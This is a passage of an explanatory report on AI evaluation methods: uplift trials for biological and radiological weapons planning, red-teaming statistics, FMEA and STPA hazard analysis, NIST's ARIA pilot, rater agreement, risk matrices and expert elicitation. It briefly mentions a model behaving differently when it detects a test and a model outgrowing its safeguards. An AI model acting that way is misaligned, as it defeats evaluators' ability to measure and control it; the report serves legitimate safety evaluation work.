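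On three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. On one set of virology questions, the novices with AI scored 28 percent, the experts 22 percent and the novices without AI 5 percent. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had up to 90, so the extra time may explain some of the difference.

The models often did better alone than with a novice. On a molecular biology benchmark, the best model scored 49 percent by itself, while novices with AI scored 25 percent. The participants may have trusted the models too little, since most tried to check the answers and those who deferred more tended to do better. On one benchmark, a set of very hard questions in many subjects called Humanity's Last Exam, novices with AI clearly beat the models alone. However, a few participants found some of its questions posted online,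 so that result is weak evidence that people added anything.

The study's design was also weaker than Active Site's. Ten people, mostly with backgrounds in the arts and social sciences, produced nearly all the written answers, alternating between working with and without AI. Comparing each person with themselves controls for differences in ability, but the results may not apply to people unlike those ten. The other 47 had programming experience, and most did one coding task each. All of them knew whether they had AI, and the people doing written tasks earned hourly pay with no bonus for correct answers.

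The difference in results is more likely due to the tasks than to newer technology, because both studies mainly used models from mid-2025, including o3 and Claude Opus 4. In Zhang and colleagues' study, participants could submit a model's answer as their own, and about 80 percent of those with AI asked for direct answers to key questions. In the laboratory trial, participants still had to keep cells alive, even if a model gave them a perfect answer. A developer that relied only on the computer-based study would probably overestimate how much the models helped with physical work. Using only the laboratory trial could lead it to miss a large gain in the planning and design that come before that work.

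### Trials with newer models

Most of the evidence about 2026 models comes from written plans. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a trial of Claude Mythos Preview in which biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 flaws, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

| Group | Number | Average critical failures |
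|---|---|---|
| People with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| People with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| People with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The Mythos Preview group did significantly better than a control group of six people who had only the internet, but the groups were too small for finer differences to mean much. People with Opus 4.6 did worse than people with the older Opus 4.5. This may have been chance, or because the Opus 4.5 group had four days to complete their 16 hours and the Opus 4.6 group had three. As with the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study, people using the model did not clearly do better than the model alone.

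Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 failures would be notable. Even the best procedure written with Mythos Preview had two failures, so none of the procedures written with it would have worked as written. The drop in the average from 6.6 to 4.3 therefore shows that the model gave better help, but not that it raised anyone's chance of success. An expert reviewing the procedure might or might not find and correct the last few mistakes.

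*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) People with a little relevant education wrote plans for hypothetical attacks. One group used a language model, another worked without it, and a third wrote plans without it on the first day and revised them with it on the second. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

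This design separates help in creating a plan from help in improving one, because a model may be better at finding mistakes in someone's work than at starting from nothing. But the study measures improvement by comparing the third group's plans before and after revision. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of the improvement could come from having a second day.

Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material increase in ability only for radiological weapons, although in other areas specialists sometimes rated the instructions in plans written with the model's help as expert-level. The specialists also estimated each plan's chance of success, as a substitute for testing whether the plans would work, which nobody could do ethically.

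For its later models, Anthropic relied partly on team exercises. In June 2026, it reported that teams of general biologists using Claude Mythos 5 outperformed teams with specialists in plant disease on a problem in the specialists' field. When Anthropic repeated the exercise in September with Claude Mythos 5.1, the teams with specialists did slightly better, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Only five teams took part, so a different choice of people could easily have reversed the result.

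These exercises suggest that a model can make up for missing expertise, but they do not measure uplift, because they compare specialists with generalists rather than people who have the model with people who don't. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably falls below the company's higher danger threshold for chemical and biological weapons. It objects that this conclusion depends too heavily on the subjective judgement of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten.

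None of these studies put people in a laboratory. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still discussed laboratory trials with more advanced models as future work.

### Keeping up with the models

Four new leading models came out while the Active Site trial was running, and its results appeared about six months after it ended. In an article for METR, one of the trial's organisers argues that large trials cannot fit into the days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The organiser proposes running them separately from releases, about every six months, and using the results to check the automated tests that companies run on each model.

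This would work only if companies could act on trial results that arrive after a model's release. A company that hosts its own model can tighten the safeguards later, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. METR's article also advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since building reliable ones can take months.

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which falls between the costs of two leading biology benchmarks, about $0.4 million and $2.9 million according to METR's article. Benchmarks are cheaper to reuse, but models soon outscore experts on most of them, so developers have to keep paying for new ones. The article describes the need for skilled staff as a greater obstacle than money, since the trial took four people more than a year.

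Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so letting participants use one more model adds little to the total. But if everyone can use every model, the trial measures the value of all the models together and cannot show which one helped. Assigning a separate group to each model would show this, but it would require recruiting many more people.

The trial also tested only one kind of threat, a novice working alone on known techniques. Testing whether AI helps a team of experts design something new would be much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and their work can't be judged against an established procedure. Even for novices, the result depends on how well they use the models. About 40 percent of Active Site's AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose it.

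*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts methods from medicine, psychology and economics to these problems. Its 33 guidelines cover construct, internal and external validity, the soundness of the statistics, and transparency. Under the guidelines, researchers should watch for unauthorised AI use in the control group, report effect sizes with confidence intervals, and state which people, tasks and models their conclusions apply to. The paper also notes that organisations use "uplift" to mean different things. OpenAI, for instance, has used it for improvements from one model to the next, a comparison that does not measure what people can do.

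The guidelines recommend using the same model version throughout a trial, so that everyone in the AI group receives the same treatment. Active Site instead added new models as they came out, including GPT-5 in the final third of the trial. This made the results more current but harder to attribute to any particular model.

The guidelines also set a stricter significance threshold for new claims that AI caused an effect, 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. This would prevent many false alarms, but detecting a doubling of Active Site's 6.6 percent would take more than 600 people per group instead of about 350. For a dangerous capability, missing a real effect may be worse than raising a false alarm.

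Researchers can learn more from the same number of people by measuring partial progress, as Hong and colleagues did with their 22 steps. Only nine people finished, but almost everyone makes some progress. Researchers would have to choose the steps in advance and show that people who get further are more likely to succeed. Otherwise, a model that helps people start but not finish would look more dangerous than it is.

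## Red-teaming, hazard analysis and other qualitative methods

Scores in the Active Site trial showed how many novices failed the DNA task, but Rodriguez and colleagues had to read notebooks and conversations with the models to find out why. *Qualitative methods* like this produce descriptions instead of scores. Others include observation, interviews, focus groups and open-ended survey questions.

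Besides missing failures that nobody thought to test for, a score doesn't show why the failures it counts happened, and it can hide who is harmed. A housing chatbot that gives good advice to 95 percent of its users gets the same score whether the other 5 percent are a random mixture or all belong to one ethnic group.

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a US civil rights group, tested whether language models steered homebuyers towards different houses according to race. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) reports that people reading the raw data found made-up facts and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed. A faulty template can make a model look more or less biased than it is, because the model never receives the intended question.

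### Red-teaming

In red-teaming, people look for ways to make a system fail, sometimes with the help of other AI models. They can follow up on strange answers and adapt to the system they are testing, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as a key advantage over benchmarks.

The harms that red-teamers find depend on who the red-teamers are. Experts can imitate malicious users and expose narrow, targeted harms, while large groups of ordinary people are better at revealing diffuse ones, according to NIST's *AI Evaluations* (2024). For example, a chemist might see at once that an answer about solvents is dangerous, but it could take hundreds of conversations to show that a chatbot gives women more cautious career advice than men.

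What a red-teaming exercise finds also depends on its organisers' choices. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) examines how practitioners decide what red-teaming is for, define categories of risk and evaluate the prompts they collect. If nobody includes housing discrimination among the categories, the exercise will probably not find any. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes an exercise in October 2024 whose organisers recruited from the 30 highest scorers in an earlier NIST pilot. Recruiting high scorers is a sensible way to find flaws, but the number they find is a poor guide to what ordinary users will encounter.

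*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that most red-teaming exercises focus on the model and neglect the application and the people around it. For example, a red team might test whether a model can write a convincing scam message but not whether a bank's fraud checks would stop the payment.

One successful attack shows that a failure is possible, but a success *rate* is harder to interpret. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that red-teaming began as a source of qualitative information, but researchers now routinely use attack success rates to rank systems. Two rates are comparable only if both are good measurements of the same quantity. A team that counts a success if any of ten attempts works will report a higher rate than a team that allows one attempt, even for the same model and the same attack. The rates can also differ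 because the teams started from different harmful requests or judged the answers differently.

### When a red team finds nothing

The more likely a red team is to find an existing flaw, the more informative its failure to find one. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a model has a certain dangerous flaw. If the red team would find the flaw 90 percent of the time when it exists, an unsuccessful search lowers that probability to 9 percent. If the team would find it only 10 percent of the time, the probability falls only to 47 percent. Readers who are told only that red-teamers found no serious problems cannot tell which case applies.

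Evaluators can estimate a red team's chance of finding a flaw by having it attack a *positive control*, a model known to have that flaw, and recording how often the team succeeds. Kaur writes that AI laboratories routinely build such models but that almost none publish the success rate. The rate may overstate the team's chances against the real target if the target behaves differently when it detects a test.

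The number of prompts is a poor measure of red-teaming effort. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each building on the last reply, has run one trial in Kaur's terms, because the messages are not independent. A second trial requires another person to start again without seeing the first person's notes.

Red-teaming reports should also state what was tested, since a team that worked only in English has learned little about how the model behaves in Hindi. Amazon (2025) reported more than 9,700 adversarial prompts in 20 categories for its Nova models. These totals give some idea of breadth, but they do not show how much work went into each category or how likely the testers were to find an existing flaw.

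Published figures can also leave the basic rate unclear. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported a response more harmful than a standard refusal for 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but gave only the number of prompts with a problem. Readers therefore can't work out what share of responses were harmful, which is closer to what a user would experience.

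A useful report of an unsuccessful search would state who the testers were, how long they worked, how many times they started over, which harms and languages they covered, which tools and safeguards were in place, and what they did not try.

### Hazard analysis

Red-teamers attack a system that already exists. Engineers can also work through a design on paper and ask how it could cause harm. In an invented meal-planning app, for example, users enter their allergies in a profile, a language model writes recipes, a filter blocks any recipe that conflicts with the profile, and the app turns the remaining recipes into a shopping list.

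In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), analysts list the ways each part of a system could fail, with the causes and consequences of each failure. They then rate each failure's severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and detection (how hard it is to catch), usually from 1 to 10, and multiply the ratings to get a *risk priority number*.

| Part | Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Priority |
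|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Puts peanuts in a recipe for someone allergic to them | 9 | 4 | 2 | 72 |
| Filter | Does not recognise satay sauce as containing peanuts | 9 | 2 | 8 | 144 |
| Shopping list | Leaves out an ingredient | 2 | 8 | 9 | 144 |

The table usefully directs attention to the filter, but it gives a possibly fatal allergic reaction the same priority as a spoiled dinner. *Comparision of Traditional and Fuzzy Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2022) lists this problem among the method's known shortcomings, along with its neglect of relations between components. The ratings may also be little more than guesses. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) ties its occurrence scale to frequencies, from below 0.01 percent to above 5 percent, but calls the scoring subjective because reliable data are often missing.

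*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) grew out of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's work on accidents. It starts from the harm rather than from individual components. According to *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), most accidents in complex software begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control, not with a broken component. The analysis has four steps.

1. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the app, the loss is an allergic reaction, and the hazard is that a user has a recipe that is unsafe for them.
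2. They draw the *control structure*, which shows who or what controls what, and what feedback each controller gets. The filter controls which recipes reach the user. The user controls the filter through the profile. The developers control both through updates, and depend on complaints to learn what is going wrong.
3. They take each control action and ask how it could be unsafe. Blocking a recipe is unsafe if it happens too late, after the ingredients are on the shopping list, or if it stops too soon, after the first recipe in a weekly plan. Failing to block a dangerous recipe is unsafe, and so is blocking so many harmless ones that the user switches the filter off.
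4. They work out why each unsafe action might occur, and change the design to prevent it.

Suppose the app checks a week's recipes on Sunday, and on Wednesday the user discovers a sesame allergy and adds it to the profile. Thursday's recipe contains sesame. The model wrote a good recipe, the filter checked it correctly against Sunday's profile, and the profile saved the change. No part failed, so an analyst filling in the FMEA table could easily miss the problem. An analyst using STPA would find it by asking what happens when a controller's information is out of date. The remedy is to check all saved recipes again whenever the profile changes.

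In *From Silos to Systems* (2024), a full description of an unsafe control action includes the controller, the action, how it goes wrong, the circumstances and the resulting hazard. Here, the filter does not block a saved recipe after the user has added an allergy, which leaves the user with an unsafe meal. It is easy to write a test from a description this specific.

Researchers have recently begun to apply STPA to the most capable AI models. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) considers the hazard that a model becomes more capable or autonomous than its safeguards were designed for. It derives the requirement that the system detect this mismatch and then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict what the model can do. Detection depends on the capability tests, so an error in those tests is one of the causes for analysts to examine.

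Neither method measures how often a failure will occur, and both depend on the analysts' knowledge of the system. STPA also takes a lot of work. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* proposes using a language model to do part of it, and applies STPA to the resulting tool. One of the hazards it finds is that a report could be emailed with unresolved errors.

### Consulting and observing people

Users and other affected people can describe harms that engineers and red-teamers would not think of, and can correct assumptions about how severe a harm is. If a travel app wrongly states that a station has a working lift, most passengers are unaffected, but a wheelchair user may be stranded. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) includes the perspective of affected individuals and communities in its definition of a societal impact assessment.

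Interviews are a good way to discover problems but not to estimate how common they are. If a problem affects 10 percent of users, and everyone affected would mention it, interviews with 20 randomly chosen users have an 88 percent chance of revealing it. If it affects 1 percent, the chance is 18 percent. Evaluators concerned about problems for wheelchair users should therefore recruit wheelchair users, and should not treat the share of interviewees who report a problem as its frequency among all users.

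Some people cannot report a harm because they never see it. A homebuyer, for example, does not know which houses a chatbot left out. To find this discrimination, evaluators can send the same request twice and change only the buyer's race. Consultation helps them decide which comparisons to make. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) recommends human review, red-teaming and field testing alongside automated benchmarks in areas such as housing and lending.

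In *field testing*, evaluators ask people to use a system as they normally would and observe what happens. Red-teaming can show that a chatbot is capable of giving dangerous advice, while a field test can show whether ordinary users come across it and what they do with it. *Reality Check* (2025) adds that contamination is less likely than in a benchmark, because developers can hardly predict what thousands of different people will type. But a field test large enough to observe rare harms would be very expensive, and people may behave more carefully when they know researchers are watching.

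### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST combined several of these methods in a programme called ARIA. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, ARIA 0.1, to which five organisations submitted seven applications. The pilot used harmless tasks as stand-ins for more serious risks. A TV guide that had to avoid spoilers stood in for systems that hold private or dangerous information, a meal planner for problems of personalisation such as harmful bias, and a travel planner for systems that confidently state falsehoods. These tasks are safe for volunteers, but a model that withholds spoilers may not protect medical records.

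Each application in NIST (2025) went through three kinds of test. In model testing, evaluators sent it a fixed script of prompts. Red-teamers then tried to make it break its rules, and field testers used it for ordinary purposes. Trained annotators judged the conversations, while red-teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires. NIST asked the red-teamers how many attacks they tried, how many worked and how much effort they needed. Their answers provide some of the information readers need to interpret red-teaming that finds no failures.

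*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains how NIST combined the results in a *measurement tree*. NIST converted every answer and annotation to a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is the highest risk. For each kind of test, the tree summarises the answers to each question, combines the questions into one score from annotators and one from users, and averages the two. The meal planner's red-teaming score, for example, is the average of 3.74 from annotators and 3.05 from users (the red-teamers). The overall score is the highest of the three test scores.

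| | Travel planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red-teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall (the highest) | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

The columns cannot be compared, because each application used a different model for a different task. Within a column, the tree shows where a high score came from. The TV guide's high score came from field testers, who found the answers unhelpful and incomplete. They mostly reported no spoilers, although annotators found some broken rules in the same kind of session. Perhaps people who have not seen a series do not always recognise a spoiler. Annotators also noted unnatural dialogue and unnecessary information across the applications.

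The meal planner did much worse in model testing than with real users. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed errors, that the model may handle scripted prompts badly, or that the script may not have resembled real use. All eight prompts in the script were about cooking hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July. The overall score of 6.30 depends entirely on how the application answered these prompts.

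Taking the highest score prevents an average from hiding one bad result, but makes the overall score sensitive to chance. If all three kinds of test had a true score of 3 and a standard error of 1, the highest measured score would average about 3.8. Greenberg and colleagues do not rank the models, partly because the method does not yet account for uncertainty. When the pilot report came out in November 2025, NIST was still working on how to carry uncertainty from the individual answers up to the top of the tree.

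The researchers are considering bootstrapping as one option, but it would not make up for a script about a single meal or for having only 19 field testers. In 2024, NIST had planned ARIA field tests with several thousand people.

In September 2026, NIST followed the pilot with a planning manual for similar evaluations. A month earlier, it had released a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a more general method that organisations can use to design assessments around their own goals.

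### When judges disagree

Qualitative judgements are uncertain, and evaluators can report that uncertainty. In 741 of the pilot's annotations, annotators considered whether an application had broken its rules. They answered yes in 185, no in 445 and "unable to determine" in 111. The rate of violations is 29 percent if we ignore the undecided cases, 25 percent if none of them were violations and 40 percent if all of them were. NIST also reports a calibrated set of annotations, in which the rate is 18 percent (49 out of 267). Calibration usually means that annotators compare their judgements and agree on how to apply the rules. This could explain the lower rate, but so could a different mix of conversations.

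When two people judge the same cases, the simplest measure of reliability is how often they agree. Suppose two raters each read 100 conversations, each marks 20 as harmful, and they agree on 80:

| | Rater B: harmful | Rater B: not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: harmful | 10 | 10 |
| Rater A: not harmful | 10 | 70 |

Agreement of 80 percent sounds good, but most conversations are harmless, so the raters would often agree even if they chose at random. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

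κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Two raters who each marked a random 20 percent as harmful would both say "harmful" 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of the time and both say "not harmful" 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of the time, so pₑ is 0.68. Then

κ = (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.375

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On a common scale, values from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair". *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of how doctors classify shoulder injuries, uses this scale but notes that its categories are arbitrary. With only 100 cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for this kappa is about 0.15 to 0.60, which spans "slight" to "moderate" agreement.

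Both raters put the rate of harm at 20 percent, but they agree on only 10 harmful conversations, and only one of them marked each of another 20. The matching rates therefore make the figure look more dependable than it is. An evaluator could report that 10 to 30 percent of the conversations were harmful, depending on whether both raters or just one must mark a conversation as harmful, and then have the raters discuss the 20 disputed cases. The discussion may reveal an ambiguous rule, or a cultural reference that only one of them understood.

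Kappa also depends on how common harm is. If each rater had marked 50 conversations as harmful and they had still agreed on 80, kappa would be 0.6. When nearly all cases get the same answer, kappa can be very low even though raters almost always agree. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, a study of a hospital checklist, raters agreed 97 percent of the time on one item, but its kappa (a version for more than two raters) was 0.027. Serious AI failures are often rare, so evaluators should publish the full table of judgements along with kappa.

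### Risk matrices

After collecting judgements like these, many organisations place each risk on a *risk matrix*, a grid of likelihood and severity bands, usually coloured from green to red. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) notes that people like matrices because they are simple and seem suitable when there is little data.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a matrix can rank risks in the wrong order even if everyone places them correctly. Take a two-by-two matrix that measures likelihood and severity from 0 to 1 and splits each at 0.5:

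| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Cell | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.51 | 0.51 | High likelihood, high severity | 0.26 |
| B | 0.49 | 1.0 | Low likelihood, high severity | 0.49 |

The matrix ranks A above B, although A's expected loss is about half of B's. A finer grid makes such errors smaller but does not remove them, because different risks still fall in the same cell and get the same rating. Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, possibly fewer than one in ten.

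Matrices do worst when more severe risks are less likely. Suppose likelihood and severity always add up to 0.75. A risk with a likelihood of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is low on both scales, so it goes in the bottom cell, with an expected loss of 0.14. A risk with a likelihood of 0.1 and a severity of 0.65 goes in a higher cell, though its expected loss is only 0.065. In this example, every risk in the bottom cell has a larger expected loss than every risk in the cells above it. A random ranking would be better, as the blog Eight to Late (2009) explains in its account of Cox's proof. Many AI risks probably have this pattern, since chatbots make trivial mistakes every day and catastrophes are rare.

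An organisation can reasonably rank risks by something other than expected loss. It may want to give catastrophes extra weight, as Kaplan and Garrick's objection to reducing risk to a single number suggests. But it should choose that weight openly instead of letting it depend on where the boundaries between cells fall.

Defenders of risk matrices usually say that the matrices help people talk. If an engineer rates a failure as rare and a nurse rates it as common, they may discover that they have different situations in mind, or that the nurse has seen cases that nobody reported. The design also affects how well people read a matrix. *The Risk Matrix*, a leaflet from the Winton Centre, a risk communication centre at Cambridge University, describes a version with larger cells for higher risks. The British government used this shape in its 2020 National Risk Register. Even with this better design,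 people answered only 11 of 18 comparison questions correctly.

Analysts who use a risk matrix for discussion should define each likelihood and severity band in numbers and mark every cell a risk could fall in, not just one. If the order of priorities matters, they should compare the estimates of likelihood and severity directly.

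## Expert estimates and the risk models built on them

Analysts need estimates to compare likelihoods directly instead of reading them off a coloured grid. They can count cases of common harms, such as a chatbot's everyday mistakes, but there are no known cases of a novice causing an outbreak with a language model's help. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that analysts would ideally test each step towards a harm in realistic conditions, or look up how often that step has happened. When they can do neither, they ask experts. The nuclear industry does the same, since serious reactor accidents are also rare.

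### Collecting estimates from experts

*Expert elicitation* is a structured procedure for obtaining numerical estimates from people who know a subject. The structure is meant to reduce predictable errors in unaided judgement. People overestimate the likelihood of events that come easily to mind, such as a hack that was widely reported last month, and in meetings they drift towards the views of whoever spoke first or is most senior.

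The *Delphi method* reduces the pressure to conform by having experts answer separately. They then read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, usually without names, and answer again. The method works even with large groups. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, covers 24 kinds of AI risk. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Rules like these make it likely that participants know the subject, but not that they are good at estimating probabilities.

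Risk modellers often use a variant called IDEA, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts make their own estimates, meet to compare reasons, and then revise their estimates privately. The organisers combine the revised estimates. The discussion is mainly useful for finding misunderstandings. If one expert puts an attack's chance of success at 2 percent and another at 40 percent, they may disagree about the attack, or they may be imagining different attackers, such as a teenager and a professional gang.

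Experts using the IDEA protocol give four answers for each quantity: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, their best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies between the two limits. Experts asked for a 90 percent interval usually make it too narrow. Letting them choose the limits first and then state their confidence reduces this error.

The organisers then have to convert the intervals to the same confidence level. Suppose an expert's best guess is 10 percent, and the expert is 70 percent confident that the true value lies between 5 and 25 percent. A simple way to turn this into a 90 percent interval is to multiply the distance from the best guess to each limit by 90/70, which gives about 4 to 29 percent.

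How organisers combine expert estimates matters most when the event is rare. Suppose five experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 1 and 10 percent. The median is 0.3 percent, but the mean is 2.3 percent, almost eight times as high, because of the one estimate of 10 percent. Using the median is safer if that expert misread the question, but it means losing a warning if the expert knows something the others don't. A report should therefore give the individual estimates as well as the combined one.

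Once the true values are known, organisers can score the experts. About nine in ten of an expert's 90 percent intervals should contain the true value, but anyone can achieve that with uselessly wide intervals. A good scoring rule therefore penalises both width and misses. One common rule for 90 percent intervals adds the width to 20 times the distance by which the interval misses the true value, and lower scores are better. If the true value is 6.6 percent, an interval of 5 to 30 percent contains it and scores 25, its width. An interval of 10 to 20 percent misses by 3.4 points and scores 10 + 20 × 3.4 = 78.

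Scoring forecasts against outcomes hardly works for catastrophes. If one expert gives an outbreak a 0.1 percent chance each year and another gives it 1 percent, each year without an outbreak favours the first expert, but so slightly that it would take about 77 such years to reach odds of two to one. The only practical check is to ask the same experts related questions that will be answered soon.

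### Predicting the Active Site trial

Active Site's laboratory trial, which found no significant benefit from AI for novices, provided such a check. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the share of novices who would complete the trial's three core tasks, as Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Thirty of the 77 were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on many subjects.

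| Group | Number | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, internet and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 30 | 8% | 16% |
| Biosecurity experts | 30 | Between the other groups | Between the other groups |
| Virologists | 17 | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The 95 percent interval for the actual internet-only rate is about 3 to 14 percent, which includes the overall median forecast of 12 percent. The interval for the AI group is about 2 to 13 percent, well below the overall median forecast of 27 percent and also below the superforecasters' forecast of 16 percent. The forecasters' clearest mistake was therefore overestimating the AI group's rate.

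Superforecasters were the most accurate and virologists the least, although virologists know the most about laboratory work. The virologists expected novices to do fairly well with or without AI, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for beginners. Their two medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by only a third, while the superforecasters' medians imply that AI would double it.

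These rankings are weak evidence about whom to ask. None of the differences between groups was statistically significant. The closest was the gap between virologists and everyone else on the AI group's success rate (p = 0.065). Parry and colleagues also resampled the forecasters many times and found the same order of groups in more than 75 percent of the samples, which leaves a fair chance that a different set of people would have produced a different order. Both success rates also turned out low, so anyone who tends to give low numbers would have done well.

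The institute also asked for the probability that a human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether from an attack or an accidental laboratory release, would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3 percent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent overall and from 0.18 to 0.10 percent among the 15 most accurate forecasters.

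A small change seems reasonable, because a trial of mid-2025 models is limited evidence about 2028 and has little bearing on laboratory accidents. The second set of answers also covered a much narrower range, but the forecasters had seen one another's numbers as well as the results. People who compare answers often agree more without becoming more accurate.

In a more useful part of the survey, forecasters said what they would conclude from future trials. If a repeat with newer models found that 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would be 0.7 percent. If half the novices succeeded with AI, the estimate would be 1.3 percent. People who say in advance how much a result should matter find it harder to explain away an unwelcome one.

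The forecasters expected the AI group's success rate in a repeat of the trial to be 7 percent in 2026 and 11 percent in 2030. These figures may be too low. Parry and colleagues note that models have improved on benchmarks faster than most forecasters expected, so the forecasters have not always overrated AI.

### From single estimates to a risk model

An estimate of 0.3 percent gives no clue to the reasoning behind it. A *risk model* divides the path to a harm into parts, estimates each one and combines them. Suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt 10 cyberattacks a year, 2 percent of the attempts succeed, and each success does $1 million in damage. The expected damage is

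100 × 10 × 0.02 × $1 million = $20 million a year

If AI raises each of the four factors by half, 150 groups make 15 attempts each, 3 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1.5 million. The total damage rises by a factor of 1.5⁴, or about 5, to $101 million. An evaluator who looked at only one factor would see a 50 percent increase and miss most of the change.

Errors multiply in the same way. If each of the four inputs could be off by a factor of 2, the product could be off by a factor of 2⁴ = 16, but only if all four errors pointed the same way. Independent errors partly cancel. On a logarithmic scale their squares add, so four equal errors make the total uncertainty √4 = 2 times as large as one. The product is then known to within a factor of about 2² = 4, or between $5 million and $80 million.

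Most risk models are too complicated for this shortcut, so analysts use *Monte Carlo sampling*. A computer picks a random value for each factor from the range the experts gave, multiplies the values and records the result. After many thousands of repetitions, the results show how likely each level of damage is. In this example, if the factor of 2 is a 90 percent range and the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, half the results fall below $20 million, but their average is about $29 million because the high combinations raise the average more than the low ones reduce it. Multiplying the four best guesses would therefore understate the expected damage.

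Engineers call this approach *probabilistic risk assessment*. They often draw the scenarios as trees. A *fault tree* starts from an accident and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it, while an *event tree* starts from one failure and works forward to the possible outcomes. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first large study of this kind, a reactor safety report known as WASH-1400. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, an article by the nonprofit SaferAI, recounts that critics attacked the study and that the Commission withdrew its support for some of the findings in 1979. But the study had concluded that much of the danger came from minor faults rather than the spectacular failures that regulators worried about, and the Three Mile Island accident, also in 1979, began with minor faults.

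Risk assessment for reactors is an encouraging but imperfect precedent for AI. A reactor has a known set of pumps and valves, and engineers can list most of the ways they fail, but nobody has such a list for a general-purpose AI model.

### Bayesian networks

Multiplying the chances of several steps gives the right answer only if each chance takes account of the steps before it. Suppose an attack has three steps, and attackers on average have a 50 percent chance at each. Treating the steps as independent gives 0.5³ = 12.5 percent. But suppose half the attackers are skilled and succeed at each step 80 percent of the time, while the other half succeed 20 percent of the time. The overall chance of success is then

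0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 0.26

or 26 percent, about twice as high. Anyone who gets through the first step is probably skilled, and so likely to get through the others.

A *Bayesian network* represents such connections as a diagram. Each variable is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second variable's probabilities depend on the first. Here, arrows would run from "skill" to each of the three steps. Analysts can also use the network to reason backwards. If an attack succeeds, the probability that the attacker was skilled is 0.256/0.26, or 98 percent.

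In a January 2026 survey of cyber thresholds, Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks to judge when AI brings a cyber risk close to a limit. The main attraction is that a network can combine expert opinion with data. For example, an analyst might treat an expert's estimate of 20 percent as two successes in 10 trials. If red-teamers then succeed in 12 of 30 attempts, the updated estimate is (2 + 12)/(10 + 30) = 35 percent. The expert's opinion counts for less as more data comes in. Modellers have used similar networks for ship collisions and for chain reactions of accidents in chemical plants, where records are also sparse.

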